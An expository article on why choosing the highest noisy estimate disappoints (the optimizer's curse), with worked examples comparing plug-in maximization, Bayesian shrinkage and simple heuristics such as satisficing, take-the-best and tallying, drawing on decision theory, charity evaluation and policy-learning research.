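# When heuristics beat explicit maximization under noisy measurement

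## What do explicit maximization, heuristics and noisy measurement mean here?

Decision theory's standard advice is to work out what each option is worth and choose the best one. This advice is hard to fault when the agent knows those values, but people, firms and machines mostly have to rely on estimates, which contain error. Choosing the option with the highest estimate tends to favour options whose values have been overestimated, and a simpler rule that ignores most of the numbers can lead to a better choice. Economists, psychologists, statisticians and AI researchers have all encountered versions of this problem, but they disagree about how much of it comes from maximizing itself rather than from doing it carelessly.

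Someone looking for a flat to rent could view twelve, give each one marks for rent, size, light, street noise and the journey to work, weight the marks, add them up and sign for the highest total. Or she could decide beforehand that the rent must stay under 1,200 a month and the journey under half an hour, and take the first flat that passes. Scoring uses far more information, but her mark for street noise comes from one visit on a Sunday morning, her weights are guesses, and the flat with the highest total is quite likely to be one she marked too generously. The simple rule doesn't use street noise, so a misleading Sunday visit can't affect her choice, but she could end up in a dark flat on a loud street. Which method's mistakes are worse depends on how inaccurate her marks are and how much the flats really differ.

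### Notation, and three kinds of decision maker

Suppose there are n options. Option i has a true value μᵢ, which the decision maker never sees, and an estimated value Vᵢ, which she does:

Vᵢ = μᵢ + εᵢ

The last term is the error. The symbols follow *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), which named the tendency of the option with the highest estimate to turn out worse than its estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an explainer of that paper, defines "true value" as the expected value one would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. Many choices are gambles, and under this definition a gamble such as a lottery ticket has a true value before the draw. The spread (standard deviation) of true values across the options is τ, and the spread of the error on option i is σᵢ. Errors average zero unless stated otherwise, so each estimate taken alone is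 unbiased.

An explicit maximizer is any procedure that gives each option a score and takes the option with the highest score. It comes in two versions. The plug-in maximizer uses Vᵢ itself as the score, as if the estimate were the truth. The name comes from statistics: *Valuing Winners* (2026), on choosing among treatments in randomized experiments, uses "plug-in estimator" for the winner's raw estimate taken at face value. The calibrated maximizer first corrects each estimate for its expected error. If true values and errors both follow bell curves, and m is the value one would expect of an option before studying it, the correction is

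corrected estimate = αᵢVᵢ + (1 − αᵢ)m, where αᵢ = 1 / (1 + (σᵢ/τ)²)

This is called shrinkage, and noisier estimates move further toward m. If every option has the same σ and the same m, all the estimates shrink by the same proportion, so their order doesn't change and the two maximizers choose the same option. They can choose different options when some estimates are noisier than others.

The third decision maker uses a heuristic, a simple rule that deliberately ignores part of the available information. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) defines the term similarly.

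A simulation in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), by the blogger titotal, applies a plug-in maximizer, a heuristic and a calibrated maximizer to the same thirty imaginary charities. The charities' true effects have a mean of zero and a spread of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The evaluators' error has a spread of 50 lives for the half that are well-grounded and 200 for the half that are speculative. The plug-in maximizer chose a speculative charity in 93% of runs, because large errors produce large estimates. The heuristic, which ignored the speculative charities and funded the one with the highest estimate among the rest, saved nearly twice as many lives on average. The calibrated maximizer saved even more. It multiplied the well-grounded estimates by 0.8 and the speculative ones by 0.2, so a speculative charity needed an estimate four times as high to win.

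That ranking depends on the simulation's assumptions. The calibrated maximizer uses the exact values of τ and σᵢ, but titotal acknowledges that real charity evaluators have no good way of finding them. Ignoring the speculative charities would also not help if they were better on average, or if their true effects varied much more.

Performance in these comparisons means the true value of the chosen option, not how far that value falls short of its estimate. A large shortfall does not imply a poor choice. Smith and Winkler's 2007 *Correction* to their paper tabulates a choice among three options whose estimates have an error spread of 1. When all three have the same true value, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average, but nothing is lost because every option is equally good. When neighbouring true values are 1 apart, the average shortfall drops to 0.54, but a wrong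 choice now loses value, and the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time.

### Where the error comes from

Noise here means random error in what a decision maker measures, estimates or computes. It can enter in three places, and the remedies differ.

The simplest source of noise is limited observation, such as a small sample, a short test or a single Sunday visit. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses loops in which a language-model system generates candidate changes, measures each one, and keeps the one that measures best. For example, a change might make the system worse by an amount e and be measured with an error whose spread is also e. The error averages zero over all possible measurements. But if the loop accepts only changes with a positive measured gain, it accepts this one about one time in six, and in those cases the measurement is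 too high by about 1.53e on average. The harmful change then looks, on average, like a gain about half as large as the harm it does. Measuring again on a fresh test would expose most such cases.

Error can also sit in the learned model or objective used to score the options. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a construction that can be illustrated with a drug. The drug's benefit rises linearly up to a certain dose, then falls linearly to zero at the maximum dose. An analyst with data spread evenly over all doses fits a single straight line starting from zero. Because the line rises throughout, the analyst prescribes the maximum dose. If the true peak lies at 90% of the maximum dose, the line predicts 95% of the peak benefit, but the patient gets none. As the peak moves closer to the maximum dose, the line fits the data better but overestimates the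 benefit at that dose by more. This error is systematic rather than random, so data from more patients would not remove it. It still affects a maximizer, because the model's highest score lies in the region where the model is wrong. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) makes the general point that optimizing against a learned model can exploit its prediction errors even when the model fits its training data very well.

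The last place noise can enter is the decision maker's own computation. *Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that much of the randomness in human choices arises there, although psychologists used to attribute most of it to the senses and the hand. In one experiment, people combined a series of visual cues to judge which category was the right answer, and they saw exactly the same trials more than once. Repeating the trials helped distinguish random error, which makes the answers vary, from a wrong but fixed method, which gives the same wrong answer each time. About two thirds of the noise in behaviour was randomness in the inference itself. This is late noise, which enters after the person has read the evidence, while she is combining it into a decision, so sharper eyesight would not reduce it.

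The same problem arises in learning. *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* distinguishes exploration, in which a person deliberately tries an option that does not look best, from imprecision in how she updates an option's value after a reward. In both cases an observer sees her pass over the better option, but in the second she may be maximizing without error over values she has miscalculated.

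### Utility, coherence and behaving "as if"

So far "value" has meant a number that somebody is trying to estimate, but economists usually derive such numbers from preferences. A utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities, or the sum of pᵢ × u(xᵢ). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* uses the example of an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20. If utility equals money, that gamble is worth €5, but it would be worth nothing if the chance of losing rose to two thirds.

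In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed what conditions an agent's preferences must meet to fit this formula. The agent must be able to rank any two gambles, and the rankings must not run in a circle. If she ranks P above Q and Q above R, some mixture of P and R must be as good to her as Q, which rules out outcomes that are infinitely better than others. Mixing the same third gamble, in the same proportion, into two others must not change which of the two she prefers. If her preferences meet these conditions, there is a utility function such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Coherence here means that an agent's choices can be represented as maximizing the expected value of one utility function.

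The theorem does not describe what goes on inside the agent. Gigerenzer (2021), in *Embodied Heuristics*, stresses that von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such choices can be represented by a utility function, and "nothing more". The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a theory may treat people as if they maximized, provided it predicts what they do. As-if maximization is therefore a pattern in behaviour, while explicit maximization is a process. Herbert Simon made a related distinction when he called behaviour "substantively rational" if it suits the agent's goals under the given conditions, whatever procedure produced it.

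Behavior can fit a maximizing model even when the process behind it involves no maximization, as when someone catches a ball. The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote that a fielder behaves as if he had solved a set of differential equations. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that players in experiments did something much simpler. Once the ball is high in the air, a player fixes his gaze on it, starts running, and adjusts his speed so that the angle of his gaze stays constant. This brings him to where the ball lands without having to compute the spot or account for wind, spin or air resistance.

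A system that maximizes can also behave as if it doesn't. When people choose twice between the same two gambles of similar expected value, they reverse themselves about a quarter of the time, according to a review that Sanborn and colleagues cite. No fixed utility function yields both choices unless the person is exactly indifferent. But we would expect such reversals from someone who recalculates expected utility each time and makes small random errors. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* warns that poor performance does not show that a person used a heuristic, because an observer can also follow the optimal strategy imprecisely. So evidence that a system's behaviour does not look like maximizing is weak evidence that it does not compute a maximum, and vice versa.

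### Satisficing and ecological rationality

The modern case for simple rules begins with *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), by the American social scientist Herbert Simon. Classical theory, Simon wrote, requires a chooser to assign a definite pay-off to every outcome, rank all the pay-offs, and know which outcomes follow from each action, or at least their probabilities. He saw no evidence that people make such computations when facing choices of any complexity. He suggested using only two pay-off values instead, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. A house seller, for example, might count any price over $15,000 as satisfactory. One reason Simon gave for treating $16,000 and $25,000 alike, although the seller would prefer the larger sum, was that offers often arrive one at a time, so the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next.

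He named the idea satisficing a year later. In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) reduce it to three steps: set an aspiration level, search until an option meets it, and if none does within a fixed period, adjust the level and keep searching. Used-car dealers follow nearly the same procedure when they start with a high price and cut it at regular intervals until the car sells.

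Maximizing can produce a satisficing rule. In the secretary problem, candidates appear in random order and an employer cannot call back anyone she has rejected. To maximize her chance of hiring the best candidate, she should reject the first 37% and then hire the first one who beats all of them. A mathematician derives this rule by maximizing that chance, but the employer can follow it just by comparing each later candidate with the best of the first 37%.

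A heuristic can predict more accurately than a method that uses more information. For decades most researchers thought people used heuristics only to save effort, giving up some accuracy, and would not want them if information took no effort to get and time were unlimited. From the 1990s on, the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues challenged that view by testing take-the-best, a rule that compares two objects on the most reliable cue that distinguishes them and ignores all the others. Experienced decision theorists guessed that it would predict 5 to 10 percentage points worse than multiple regression, the standard statistical method for weighting many cues, but averaged over 20 studies it predicted better. The comparison did not take effort into account, so saving effort cannot explain the result. Gigerenzer and Brighton favour the explanation that estimating fewer quantities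 leaves fewer chances to mistake noise for signal.

Their research programme is called ecological rationality, the view that how good a rule is depends on the environment in which someone uses it. Artinger and colleagues distinguish risk from uncertainty. Under risk, the chooser knows all the options, outcomes and probabilities, and satisficing typically does worse than optimizing. Under uncertainty, she cannot even list what might happen, and simple rules often match or beat complicated ones. In AI, *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent* (2026) builds on the programme and argues that fields such as finance and computing wrongly equate bounded rationality, Simon's term for reasoning within real limits, with maximizing expected utility.

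Many economists would say that a person who follows a simple rule is still maximizing, once we count the effort of thinking and the limits on information. This disagreement is partly about words and partly about performance. If a heuristic beats a plug-in maximizer, which treats noisy estimates as exact, that shows it is a mistake to trust those estimates. The heuristic might still lose to a maximizer that allows for the noise. The questions are therefore when a heuristic obtains more true value than an explicit maximizer, and whether it keeps that advantage after the maximizer's estimates are calibrated for noise.

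The other question concerns trained systems, such as neural networks, which learn their behaviour from imperfect data and feedback. If noise can make simple rules perform better than explicit maximization, training might favour the rules. That would not by itself show, as some people conclude, that noise makes such systems less likely to become coherent maximizers, because a network built entirely out of learned rules could still behave as if it were maximizing, as the fielder does.

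## Does picking the highest estimate lead to worse choices or only to disappointment?

In Smith and Winkler's example, three options are each worth exactly 0, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so a decision maker who picks that option gets, on average, 0.85 less than expected. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces the example with Smith and Winkler's figures for other numbers of options.

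The expected disappointment grows with the number of options, but more and more slowly. Measured in standard deviations of the estimation error, it is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. With thirty it is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Doubling the error's standard deviation doubles the expected disappointment.

The true values don't have to be equal. Ben-Haim gives a short proof that needs only unbiased estimates. Let i be the option with the highest estimate, which she chooses, and j the option that is really best. Then

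Vᵢ − μᵢ ≥ Vᵢ − μⱼ ≥ Vⱼ − μⱼ

The first step holds because no option has a higher true value than j, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than i. The right side is the error in the estimate of one fixed option, which averages zero, so the disappointment on the left averages zero or more.

The middle term probably explains a mistake in the original paper. For three options whose true values lie 1 apart, Smith and Winkler first reported an expected disappointment of 0.22 instead of 0.54. In their correction, they attributed the mistake to a simulation error but didn't say what it was. The middle term averages 0.22 in this case, so the simulation seems to have compared the top estimate with the true value of the best option instead of the chosen one. Of the 0.54, 0.22 is only optimism, and the remaining 0.32 is the value she actually loses, on average, by sometimes choosing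 the wrong option.

All of these figures assume independent errors, and shared errors weaken the curse. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times in four, and the decision maker then overestimates the option she takes. But two plans for developing the same oil field might both depend on one guess about how much oil is there. If that guess is the only source of error, both estimates are too high or both are too low, so the estimate for the chosen plan is right on average.

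### When correcting the estimates changes the choice

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) stresses in the blog post *The optimizer's curse* that the problem is over-optimism about the result, not the decision itself. When he is right depends on how the best possible correction affects the ranking.

The shrinkage formula from the previous section follows from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for combining prior knowledge with new evidence. It weights the estimate and the prior mean m in proportion to their precisions, 1/σ² and 1/τ², and α is the estimate's share of the total weight. The correction removes the expected disappointment by changing the sense in which the estimates are unbiased. Raw estimates are unbiased in that, for any given true value, they average out to that value. Corrected estimates are unbiased in that, among all options with the same raw estimate, the true values average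 out to the corrected one. A decision maker needs the second property because she sees only the estimates, not the true values. Picking the highest corrected estimate then introduces no new bias, because her choice depends only on numbers the correction has already taken into account.

With one prior and one level of noise, the correction doesn't change the ranking of the options. If m = 0 and α = 0.5, for example, estimates of 3, 2 and 1 become 1.5, 1 and 0.5. She should expect half of what she had hoped for, but she should still take the first option. The 0.32 she loses through wrong choices in the three-option example is therefore due to noise in the estimates, and no rule based on the same estimates can avoid that loss without more information to tell the options apart.

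When some options are measured with more noise than others, picking the highest estimate can lead to a worse choice. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and spread 1. If the first option has an estimate of 3 and an error spread of 2, then α is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 and the estimate shrinks to 0.6. If the second has an estimate of 2 and an error spread of 0.5, then α is 0.8 and the estimate shrinks only to 1.6. The plug-in maximizer picks the first option and the calibrated maximizer picks the second, which is worth 1.0 more in expectation.

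A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. The first box was labelled 50, with almost no error. Each of the other nine labels was the number of coins inside plus the difference between two random numbers of up to 20. The highest of these labels was 60, but each of those nine boxes held 45 coins. With nine noisy labels, at least one was very likely to be much too high.

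Over-optimism can also spoil the decision whether to take any of the options at all, even when the choice among them was fine. Suppose the three worthless options are three ways of running a project, and the decision maker could keep a sure 0.5 by dropping the project. The highest of the three estimates exceeds 0.5 about two times in three, and each time she gives up the 0.5 for a project worth nothing. Gelman's own setting is a decision tree, in which an analyst makes the best-looking choice at each of many branches and then uses the estimates for those choices to value the whole tree. The total is too high, which would matter if someone compared the tree with an alternative whose value was estimated more reliably.

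### A fixed rule against two maximizers

The correction can also change the ranking when the options have different priors. In the simplest case, with two options, we can compare all three kinds of decision maker exactly.

Let D be the true advantage of option 1 over option 2. Across many decisions, D follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so option 2 is better 16% of the time. The decision maker sees a measurement x of D, with a normal error whose standard deviation is t. If we count option 2 as worth zero, the fixed rule "always take option 1" earns 1.00 on average, whatever the measurement error.

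The plug-in maximizer takes option 1 whenever x is above zero. The calibrated maximizer first shrinks the measurement toward the prior mean of 1, which gives an expected advantage of 1 + (x − 1)/(1 + t²). This is positive whenever x is above −t², so the noisier the measurement, the further x must fall below zero before she abandons option 1. On average, the plug-in maximizer earns Φ(1/s) + φ(1/s)/s and the calibrated maximizer earns Φ(s) + φ(s)/s, where s = √(1 + t²) and Φ and φ are the standard normal cumulative distribution function and density.

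| Error spread t | Always option 1 | Plug-in maximizer | Calibrated maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

With perfect measurement, picking the option with the higher estimate earns 0.08 more on average than the fixed rule, which ignores the data. This gain shrinks as the noise grows, and the plug-in maximizer makes worse choices than the fixed rule once t passes about 0.88, which is still less than the spread of the true advantage. At t = 3, she switches to option 2 in 38% of cases, although it is better in only 16%. If the measurement were pure noise, she would be choosing at random and would earn 0.50 on average.

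The calibrated maximizer never does worse than the fixed rule in this example, because she can ignore the measurement. At t = 3 she switches to option 2 less than once in a thousand decisions, so her choices are almost indistinguishable from those of someone who follows the rule, even though she computes an expected value every time.

The fixed rule does well only because it builds in the knowledge that option 1 is usually better. If D averaged 0 instead of 1, always taking option 1 would earn nothing, while the plug-in maximizer would earn 0.28 at t = 1 and more than zero at any level of noise. A rule that ignores the measurement therefore needs a good reason to prefer the option it names, and the plug-in maximizer's mistake is to ignore that reason once she has a measurement.

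### Policies learned from data

Companies and public agencies make many such choices at once. An analyst fits a model to records of past cases to predict how each person would fare under each available treatment, then gives each person the treatment with the highest prediction. Researchers call this rule a policy. The analyst must also estimate how much the policy improves on current practice, and the easy way is to average the model's predictions for the treatments the policy picks.

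In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and Bryce McLaughlin searched ten years of *Management Science* for papers that estimated a model, used it to optimize a decision and reported the gain. Of the 55 they found, all but two relied on a model to evaluate the policy, and 35 used exactly the same model that had produced it. The most common defence, given in 25 papers, was that the model predicted accurately.

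A model's accuracy offers little protection here, because analysts measure it on past cases, while a new policy moves people to treatments that few people like them have received. A better safeguard is sample splitting, in which the analyst chooses the policy with one part of the data and evaluates it with a second model fitted to another part. This works if the errors are random noise, because the second model's errors are then independent of the choice. It fails when both models make the same systematic mistake, as in the previous section's drug example, where any straight line fitted to the doses would overrate the highest one.

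The three researchers construct a case in which even a model flexible enough to contain the truth does not solve the problem. Suppose an agency has sent nearly all refugees to city B and a few, at random, to city A. A refugee's prospects equal b times a single score x in both cities, so the choice of city makes no difference. The score averages zero with a spread of 1. The analyst's model has one coefficient for x and an additional one for x among people sent to B. Because nearly everyone went to B, the analyst can estimate precisely that the two coefficients add up to b, but can barely tell how much belongs to each.

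The analyst uses ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients to keep the estimates stable. It splits b evenly between the two coefficients, so the fitted model predicts an effect of bx in city B but only half of that in city A. For a person with a negative score, the predicted effect is bad in both cities but half as bad in A, so the policy sends her there and the model shows a gain. This apparent gain averages about 0.2b per person, and none of it is real. A second model, fitted to fresh data, splits b in the same way and so seems to confirm the gain.

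This case depends on how rare city A is in the records. If a fixed share of refugees went there, enough data would reveal the right split. But real data sets have many characteristics and treatments, so almost all of them will have some rare combinations.

The researchers also simulated refugee placement on a realistic scale, with 43 locations and with personal characteristics that matched published American figures. A refugee's chance of finding work depended on the person and on the location, but not on the combination of the two. Since every location had a fixed number of places to fill, no assignment could raise the expected employment rate. Evaluating the optimized assignment with a model nevertheless produced estimated gains of around 60%. Two earlier model-based studies of real refugee data had reported gains of 22–75%. The simulation shows that the method would have produced similar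 gains even if there had been none, but it doesn't prove that the reported gains were false. Bansak and colleagues, who wrote one of the two studies, have since developed estimates that do not depend on a model.

In both refugee examples, every assignment was equally good by design, so the policy does no harm. These examples show only that picking the highest estimate can lead to disappointment. In the drug example, it also leads to a bad decision.

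If people were assigned at random in the past, an analyst can evaluate a policy without a model. The analyst counts only the people who were sent where the policy would have sent them, and gives more weight to those who were unlikely to be sent there. This estimate is unbiased on a fresh sample, but it is very noisy because few people match the policy when there are 43 possible places.

An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, starts from that noise. They observe that the usual corrections repair the estimate of a policy's value but don't help find a better policy. Their method looks for policies that combine a large expected gain with a good chance of passing a significance test on fresh data. The policy most likely to pass stays close to current practice. It adjusts each person's probability of getting each treatment,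 with larger adjustments where the treatments differ more and the outcomes vary less. Any further increase in the expected gain makes a policy less likely to pass. In somewhat pathological cases, the policy with the highest expected gain becomes less likely to pass as the number of people grows. In simulations, the method found improvements that passed the test where ordinary optimization failed.

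The decision maker accepts a smaller expected gain in return for proof that the policy works. If she trusted the predicted averages and could adopt any policy she liked, she would do better on average by maximizing the expected gain and skipping the test. The method is useful when she doesn't trust the predictions enough to do that, or when her organization won't adopt a policy that fails the test. The method still maximizes a score, but the score accounts for how someone will check the result.

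### Where does the prior come from?

The calibrated maximizer in the two-option example knew that option 1 was better by 1 on average. If she had wrongly believed that it was worse by 1, then at t = 1 she would take option 1 only when the measurement exceeded 1, and would earn 0.78, less than the plug-in maximizer's 0.98. At t = 3 she would need a measurement above 9, which would almost never occur, and she would earn about 0.01. Misjudging the noise does less harm. If she has the right prior but thinks the measurement is noisier than it is, she earns an amount between what the fixed rule and perfect calibration would earn. If she thinks it is less noisy, she earns an amount between what perfect calibration and the plug-in maximizer would earn.

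So a bad correction can be much worse than none, and a real decision maker has to find a prior. She can sometimes derive one from the estimates themselves. When errors are independent of true values, the variance of the estimates is the variance of the true values, τ², plus the variance of the errors, σ². If a company tests hundreds of similar changes to its website, and the estimated effects have a standard deviation of 5 while the errors have a known standard deviation of 4, then the true effects have a standard deviation of 3, because 25 − 16 = 9. Hierarchical Bayesian models, one of the remedies Gelman favours, are a more careful version of this method.

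Chris Smith (not the Smith of Smith and Winkler) argues that this is rarely possible in philanthropy. He was an analyst for about two and a half years at GiveWell, which ranks charities by cost-effectiveness, and was the point person on its main cost-effectiveness analyses for most of that time. In *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (Coverage Critic, 2019), he accepts that Bayesian correction may work very well for an organization with long records of both its estimates and the results. But nobody has rigorously measured what most charitable programmes achieve, and many causes are too new to have a record. He calls the Bayesian remedy a "wrong-way reduction", David Chapman's term for a simple solution that requires something even harder to obtain than an answer to the original problem.

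One suggestion for managing without the data is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely, which Smith thinks works in some situations and is terrible in others. GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky prefers to rely on an intuitive prior, because his intuition draws on far more experience than he could write down in a formula. Smith agrees that intuitions deserve weight but denies that they amount to a probability distribution. He thinks calling this a Bayesian adjustment makes ordinary good judgement look like a mathematical method. He recommends favouring projects that look good under several different models and testing the models where results are observable, but admits that he has no formula to offer.

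The essay drew several replies in a 2019 thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter argued that the curse doesn't change the ranking unless evaluators compare well-understood projects with poorly understood ones. For projects with a common prior, that follows from the shrinkage formula. Smith answered that poorly understood projects also differ in how firm their evidence is, and that we only partly know those differences. The commenter also pointed out that any particular prior is as hard to attack as it is to defend, and that other methods have their own curses. For example, if an evaluator picks the project that looks good under the most models, that count will tend to be too high. This is true, but it concerns disappointment and doesn't tell us which method picks the better projects, which a donor would want to know.

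In *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (December 2023), GiveWell says it mostly deals with the optimizer's curse by sceptically adjusting the inputs to its models, one at a time. The best-known case is a trial in which treating children for parasitic worms appeared to raise their adult income by 10%. GiveWell multiplies this effect by 0.13, because nobody has replicated the result and it seems too large given the modest effects on schooling. For vitamin A supplements the factor is 0.74, and for seasonal malaria medicine GiveWell takes the evidence more or less at face value. If we read the deworming factor as normal shrinkage toward zero, it implies that the errors are spread about 2.6 times as widely as the plausible true effects.

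GiveWell also found cases where it had not been sceptical enough. To estimate how much mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide reduces the value of bed nets, it had averaged the test results from each country, even though results within many countries ranged from 0% to 100%. It therefore cut the value of nets by 59% in Chad but by only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria. It now thinks that most of that difference may be noise, and that it may have directed money away from Chad as a result. It planned to shrink the country figures toward a common estimate.

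Noah Haber, who won a prize in GiveWell's contest for criticism of its work, proposed estimating a range for each programme's cost-effectiveness and ranking programmes by a low point in that range, such as the 20th percentile. This rule needs no prior for the final figure. GiveWell objected that its inputs already allow for uncertainty, so the rule would penalize uncertain programmes twice. Applied to raw estimates, the rule is a rough substitute for shrinkage. In the earlier example, with estimates of 3 and 2 and error spreads of 2 and 0.5, the 20th percentiles are about 1.3 and 1.6, so the rule picks the right option. But if the noisier estimate were 3.5 instead of 3, its 20th percentile would be about 1.8 and the rule would pick that option, although its corrected value would be only 0.7, compared with 1.6 for the other.

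titotal is not fully convinced that GiveWell's approach is good enough, because GiveWell seems to adjust each programme's estimate in isolation and ignore its own selection among them. In theory, properly corrected estimates need no further correction for selection, so this is a problem only if the adjustments are too small for the more uncertain programmes. GiveWell concedes that it cannot check whether they are, because it typically doesn't observe the true values.

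titotal has more confidence in a simpler measure. GiveWell runs a fund that supports only programmes with a large evidence base of randomized trials, and this avoids most of the problem. It is a heuristic in the sense used here. A donor who follows it doesn't need a prior for speculative programmes, but she will also miss any that are really better.

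## When does estimating fewer quantities give better decisions?

So far the decision maker has had a fixed set of estimates, which she either trusted or corrected. She can also decide how many quantities to estimate. Each extra quantity lets her model match the world more closely, but she has to estimate it from the same limited data, and that estimate will contain error too.

Statisticians describe this trade-off by splitting the error of a prediction into parts. Suppose the outcome she wants to predict is h(x) + e, where h(x) is the true pattern and e is noise that no model can predict. From one sample of data she fits a model, which predicts g(x). Another sample would have given her a different g(x), and ḡ(x) is the average over all samples of that size. Then

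expected squared error = (ḡ(x) − h(x))² + average of (g(x) − ḡ(x))² + variance of e

The three terms are squared bias, variance and irreducible noise. Bias is the error that would remain if she averaged her predictions over many samples, and variance measures how much her predictions change from one sample to the next.

In *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, Brighton and Gigerenzer illustrate how estimating fewer quantities can improve predictions, using an imaginary town whose temperature over the year follows a cubic curve. They drew samples of 30 days, added measurement error with a standard deviation of 2°F, and fitted polynomials ranging from a straight line to degree 10. Straight lines and quadratics are biased because they cannot take the shape of a cubic. Polynomials of degree 3 and above have no bias, but each term added beyond the cubic increases the variance. The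 quadratic still predicted better than the degree-10 polynomial, which could have reproduced the true curve exactly.

Ignoring a cue can improve predictions when there are too few cases to estimate its effect well. Suppose a cue has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, is unrelated to the other cues, and raises the outcome by b per unit. Leaving it out adds b² to the expected squared error, while estimating b from n cases adds about σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Leaving the cue out is therefore better when n is below σ²/b². If b is 0.2 and σ is 1, the break-even point is 25 cases. With 10 cases, leaving the cue out adds 0.04 and estimating its effect adds 0.10, so treating the effect as zero gives better predictions even though it isn't zero. If we knew roughly how large such effects tend to be, we could do better still by shrinking the estimate toward zero,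 which would add only 0.029.

### Take-the-best and tallying

Choosing between two options takes less accuracy than predicting their values, because only the order matters. Scores can be far too high for both options and still put them in the right order. A rule that isn't designed to estimate the values accurately can therefore still lead to good choices.

Take-the-best, the one-cue rule that Gigerenzer's group tested, works as follows when the cues have yes-or-no answers and the question is which of two objects is larger:

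1. Order the cues by validity, and look at the most valid one first.
2. If the two objects differ on that cue, stop. Otherwise go on to the next cue.
3. Choose the object that has the favourable answer on the cue where the search stopped.

The validity of a cue is the share of correct answers it gives among the pairs where it gives an answer. Suppose someone knows the populations of nine towns, and four of them have a football team in the top division. That makes 20 pairs in which one town has a team and the other doesn't. If the town with the team is larger in 18 of them, the cue's validity is 0.90.

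Tallying, also called unit weighting, counts the favourable answers for each object and chooses the object with more. The user has to know which answer to each cue is favourable, but not how much the cue matters. Multiple regression estimates a weight for every cue, accounting for how the cues overlap, and adds up the weighted answers.

The three methods can disagree, as in this invented comparison of two towns:

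| Cue | Validity | Regression weight | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-division team | 0.90 | 5 | yes | no |
| University | 0.75 | 2 | no | yes |
| Airport | 0.67 | 1 | no | yes |

Take-the-best stops at the football team and chooses town A. Tallying chooses town B by two cues to one. Regression gives A 5 points and B 3, so it also chooses A. But a different sample of nine towns might have produced weights of 4, 3 and 2, and regression would then have chosen B by 5 points to 4. Take-the-best would have changed its answer only if the new towns had changed the order of the cues.

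Tallying, which gives every cue equal weight, drew attention first. In the 1970s the psychologist Robin Dawes and others found that equal weights, and even random ones, could predict almost as well as regression and sometimes better. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, distinguished colleagues told Dawes at conferences that this was impossible. The comparison was slightly unfair to regression, because the researchers tested only regression on new data.

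In 1999 Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein corrected this in the 20-study contest mentioned earlier, which took half of its data sets from a textbook on regression. The task was to predict, for example, which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate, which stretch of highway had more accidents, or which person had more body fat. Collins gives the averages in *Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and the ABC Research Group's Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart*, a review of the book that reported the contest. On the data used for fitting, regression was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On new data, regression fell to 68% and take-the-best to 71%, with tallying in between. Take-the-best used 2.4 cues on average, while the other two used all the available cues, an average of 7.7.

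A fourth rule, which looked at the cues in random order, scored three points below regression on new data. So using little information isn't enough. Take-the-best still has to learn from the data which cues are most valid, and the order it learns raises its score by about six points.

Take-the-best led regression by three points when Czerlinski and colleagues reduced every cue to a yes-or-no answer, which discards much of the information regression normally uses. When they gave regression the actual quantities, the two methods tied at 76% on new data. It is still impressive that a simple rule can match regression, but the three-point lead doesn't show that take-the-best is more accurate in general. Most of the data sets were also tiny. Many had between 10 and 30 objects, and only two had more than 100.

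### Which environments favour simple rules?

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every cue and better on at least one. The dominant option wins under any positive weights, so take-the-best, tallying and regression with the right signs all choose it. In these cases, estimating the weights can only make the decision worse, because a small sample may give a good cue a negative weight by chance.

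A weaker form of dominance is enough if we know the order of the weights. We can go down the cues from most to least important, keeping a running count of each option's favourable answers. If option A's count is never behind and is ahead at some point, A wins for any positive weights that decrease down the list. An option with the answers yes, no, yes therefore beats one with no, yes, no, and we don't need to use data to estimate by how much.

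Where no option dominates, take-the-best can still match the best linear model. Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage proved that the two always agree if they rank the cues in the same order and each cue outweighs all the later ones together. The weights in the table above meet the second condition because 5 is more than 2 + 1 and 2 is more than 1, so no combination of lower cues could overturn a higher one.

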